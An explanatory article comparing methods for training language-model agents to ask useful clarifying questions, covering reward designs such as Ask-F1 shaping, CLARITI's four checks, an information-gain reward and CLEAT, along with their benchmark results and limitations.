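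Trinh and colleagues based a reward on Ask-F1 because it penalizes agents for asking too little and for asking too much. An agent would receive the Ask-F1 score only at the end of a long run, which makes it hard to learn from, so they split it into smaller rewards. The agent gains 0.3 points for each question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for each one that is irrelevant or asks about something it has already resolved. At the end, it also receives a reward equal to the share of blockers it asked about.

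| Behaviour in a task with four blockers | Reward |
|---|---|
| No questions | 0 |
| One question, one blocker found | 0.55 |
| Four questions, four blockers found | 2.2 |
| 24 questions, four blockers found | 0.2 |

With the penalty, the last agent scores far lower than one that asks four good questions, but still higher than one that asks none. In such a task, finding a new blocker earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points and a miss loses only 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected score whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker, which is a low threshold given that a user has to read every question.

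They trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, separately for database and coding work. Precision, recall and pass@3 rose in both areas. The reward didn't depend on whether the final query or code worked, so the higher pass rates suggest that the model used the answers to its questions. With 30 test tasks, though, solving one more task adds more than 3 percentage points.

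Training only on database tasks also improved the model's questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, although these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognizing gaps it can't resolve alone. That is plausible, since a habit specific to databases wouldn't help in a coding project. But both sets of tasks use the same question tool, simulated user and three kinds of blocker, so the model may partly have learned how HiL-Bench works. Every HiL-Bench task also contains blockers, so the model never practised on a task with complete instructions, where it should ask no questions.

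### Four checks on every question

Vijayvargiya and colleagues continued training their 8-billion-parameter model, which they call CLARITI, with a reward that looks for several kinds of bad question. They decided against rewarding it for solved tasks. That would have required a coding agent to attempt the whole repair, in up to 30 steps, for every set of questions, and a failure wouldn't have revealed which question was at fault. Instead, another language model applies four checks in order:

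| Check | What it rewards | Example of a question it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | The report doesn't already contain the answer | Which exit code did the build return, when the report gives it |
| Diversity | The question is specific to this report and differs from the others | A request for "reproduction steps" that would suit any bug |
| Answerability | The complete report contains the answer | The order in which internal components run |
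| Relevance | The answer is of a kind that helps agents fix bugs | What a linked page contains, while the error message is missing |

The order of the checks matters because a question whose answer is already in the shortened report would still pass the answerability check, since the complete report contains that answer too. A set of questions that fails an early check therefore earns nothing, whatever it would score on the later ones. Otherwise, the reward is the average of the four scores.

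Each score is a share or an average over the questions, so five good questions score no higher than one. This removes the incentive to ask more just to raise the score. It could also lead the model to ask too few questions, because the reward gives no credit for covering every missing detail, but CLARITI asked more questions after this training than before. For one report, GPT-5 nano asked only for information the report already gave and GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI asked nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this restraint is a by-product of the checks rather than a rule the model learned.

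They trained on 1,000 reports and tested on 250 from other software projects, leaving out one check at a time to see how much it mattered:

| Training | Questions per report | Answerable questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 1.5 | 38.2% | 24.2% |
| All checks except answerability | 2.5 | 34.1% | 24.4% |
| All checks except relevance | 2.2 | 39.0% | 32.0% |
| All four checks | 3.0 | 37.3% | 36.8% |

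With all four checks, CLARITI recovered 75% of the loss from missing details. The coding agent solved only three more tasks with CLARITI's questions than with GPT-5's, a difference that could easily be chance. Error information, which the researchers ranked as the most valuable kind, was the subject of 26% of CLARITI's questions and 10% of GPT-5's.

The effect of the answerability check is harder to explain. Leaving it out lowered the solve rate by 12 percentage points but the share of answerable questions by only 3 points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context and harm its performance. A 3-point difference seems too small to cause the whole drop in solve rate, so other differences between the trained models probably contributed.

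Even after training, nearly two-thirds of CLARITI's questions had no answer in the complete report. CLARITI also asks all its questions in one round before the agent starts work, so the experiment didn't test whether the reward helps with gaps that appear later.

### Rewarding what the answer reveals

A different way to discourage needless questions is to measure how much each answer teaches the model. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, do this with the probability that the model assigns to a written description of what the user really wants:

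reward = (log *P*(goal after the answer) − log *P*(goal before the question)) / *L*

*L* is the number of tokens in the description, and dividing by it keeps long goals from counting more than short ones. On the log server, suppose the user wants a 90-day limit and the description is a single token. With natural logarithms, the rewards might be:

| What the model does | Probability before | Probability after | Reward |
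|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the age limit while unsure | 70% | 99% | 0.35 |
| Asks about it when nearly certain | 95% | 99% | 0.04 |
| Asks something distracting | 70% | 65% | −0.07 |
| Asks nothing | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A question that confuses the model scores lower than not asking. But the question in the second row still scores slightly higher than not asking, because the reward doesn't account for the user's time. The reward also doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong guess, so a question about a deletion earns no more than an equally informative one about a harmless search.

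If the simulated user revealed the whole goal whenever the model asked "Can you tell me more?", the model would earn the highest reward for a vague question. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a simulated user that gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

The trained model, Qwen3-1.7B, works beside a separate agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, it either asks the user a question or stays silent. It learned from 500 customer-service conversations about online shopping in τ-Bench, a test of agents that use a company's software on behalf of customers. Deng and colleagues then tested it on 115 other shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that a Qwen3-8B agent completed with different question-askers.

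| Question-asker | Questions per task | Shopping | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 2.9 | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Trained only on the probability after the answer | 2.4 | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the information-gain reward | 1.3 | 18.3% | 17.3% |
| None, but complete instructions | 0 | 20% | 16% |

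The clearest benefit is the drop from 4.2 questions per task to 1.3. The changes in success are small, and there was little room for larger ones, because even complete instructions raised the agent's average success only from 15.4% to 18%. On the airline tasks, the agent succeeded 17.3% of the time with questions and 16% with complete instructions. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that learning details gradually can work better than receiving them all at once, but the difference amounts to less than one of the 50 tasks.

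The airline scores in the fourth and fifth rows differ by 7 points, which is puzzling because the paper's formulas imply that training with either reward should have the same result. The method ranks questions only against others that the model could have asked at the same point in the same conversation. All of them share the same starting probability, so subtracting it shouldn't change which question ranks highest. If the gap comes from chance or from details of the training, the other differences in the table may too.

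Results with five different agents are more convincing. Average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, and every agent improved. An untrained Qwen3-8B asked twice as many questions as the trained model, and success was slightly lower than without questions, at 23.0%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger agent, the untrained model helped as much as the trained one (39.6% and 39.7% success), but it asked 2.7 questions per task instead of 0.7.

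### Comparing asking with carrying on

An answer can tell an agent a lot about the user without helping it choose what to do. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. An information-gain reward might favour asking which airline the user prefers, because the answer reveals something about the user, even though it can't affect the choice. The value-of-information rule would favour asking when the user has to arrive, because that answer can decide between the flights.

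CLEAT, a training method that Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, estimates the value of a question by running the task both ways. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the agent carries on in some runs and asks a particular question first in others:

value of asking = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

Suppose the agent on the log server continues without asking in two runs and scores 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. If it asks about the age limit in two other runs and scores 1 both times, that question is worth 0.5. If it asks about the file format in one run and scores 0, that question is worth −0.5. A single estimate is unreliable with so few runs, so the method needs many conversations to learn from.

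The runs train a small program, called the controller, to predict the value of each possible question. At the same time, they use the model's own scores to train it to choose questions and use the replies. When the agent is in use, the controller has it ask the question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is above zero.

A needless question therefore earns nothing, even if the run ends well, because the agent would have done equally well without it. The comparison also reflects the agent's ability. If an agent ignores the answers it gets, its questions have no value, however sensible they sound. As the agent improves, some questions become more useful and others become unnecessary, so the controller has to keep learning. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating it early, scores fell by 1 to 7 points across six tests.

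As with the information-gain reward, the formula accounts for the user's time only if the developer sets a penalty for asking questions. The formula allows a penalty per question, but Huang and colleagues left it at zero wherever a benchmark didn't specify one. Some benchmarks do limit the number of turns, so a question can still leave the agent with fewer turns for the work.

### The IN3 test

IN3 (2024) tests whether an agent recognizes vague instructions by giving it a mix of vague and complete ones. One vague instruction asks for a Python script that reads a table and calculates "the average", without naming a column. Judgement accuracy is the share of instructions the agent handles correctly, by asking about the vague ones and going ahead with the complete ones. Recovery is the share of missing details the agent obtains, weighted by importance.

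Huang and colleagues compared several training methods on IN3, all starting from Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Judgement accuracy | Missing details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 54.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on task scores | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| Information-gain reward | 66.7% | 53.7% |
| CollabLLM's method | 67.9% | 56.4% |
| Imitation of examples | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% | 67.6% |

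CLEAT also beat a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and no extra training, which scored 70.1% on judgement. CLEAT asked questions on 85.6% of the vague instructions, but its overall accuracy was 84.0%, so it must have asked needless questions on more than 16% of the complete ones. That figure is about 18% if half the instructions are vague, and about 31% if nine in ten are. An agent that always asks would have an accuracy equal to the share of vague instructions, so 84.0% is much more impressive if half the instructions are vague than if most are.

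Before each decision CLEAT makes, a fixed model lists up to six details that might be missing, and the agent chooses from this list. The other methods in the table had no such list. When Huang and colleagues gave the same list to the model trained on task scores, its accuracy rose from 66.1% to 70.0%, so the list explains only part of CLEAT's advantage. The researchers also adapted the other methods themselves, and the original designers might have obtained better results.

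CLEAT had the highest average score on all ten tests, which covered travel planning, customer service and other tasks. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 13 points on travel planning to less than 1 point on telecom support, where the lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

In one AskMind problem, the agent had to find an odd number *t* below 23 whose modular inverse is *t* + 2, but the problem didn't give the modulus. CLEAT asked for the modulus, learned it was 23 and correctly answered 17. Two other trained models assumed a modulus and got the problem wrong. But CLEAT obtained every missing detail in only 35% of AskMind tasks, compared with 24% for the untrained model.

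### Small models and simulated users

The trained models in these experiments have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, so it isn't clear how much the methods would add to a leading model. On AskMind, models trained with CLEAT beat those trained on task scores by 9.2 points in correct answers at 1.7 billion parameters, 8.7 at 4 billion and 2.1 at 8 billion. On a similar test of questions with false premises, the lead was 0.5, 2.6 and 2.5 points at the same sizes, so the advantage doesn't always shrink as models grow. A developer may not need to retrain the largest model, since Deng and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model improved the results of DeepSeek-V3.2.

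The teams of Zhang, Trinh, Deng and Huang all used simulated users for both training and testing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used one only for testing, because during training a language model scored CLARITI's questions without anyone answering them. A model can overfit to a particular simulator, just as it can to a benchmark. Two of the teams took some precautions against this. Zhang's team tested with a different simulator from the one used in training, and Deng's team trained with a stricter simulated user than the standard one in τ-Bench.

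Training on conversations with real people would be difficult, because the rewards depend on knowing what the user wants before the agent asks. Trinh and colleagues get this knowledge from a register of blockers, Vijayvargiya and colleagues from the complete report, and Deng and colleagues from a written goal. CLEAT also has to return to the same point in a conversation and try something else, usually five times, but a real user can't forget what was said and start again.
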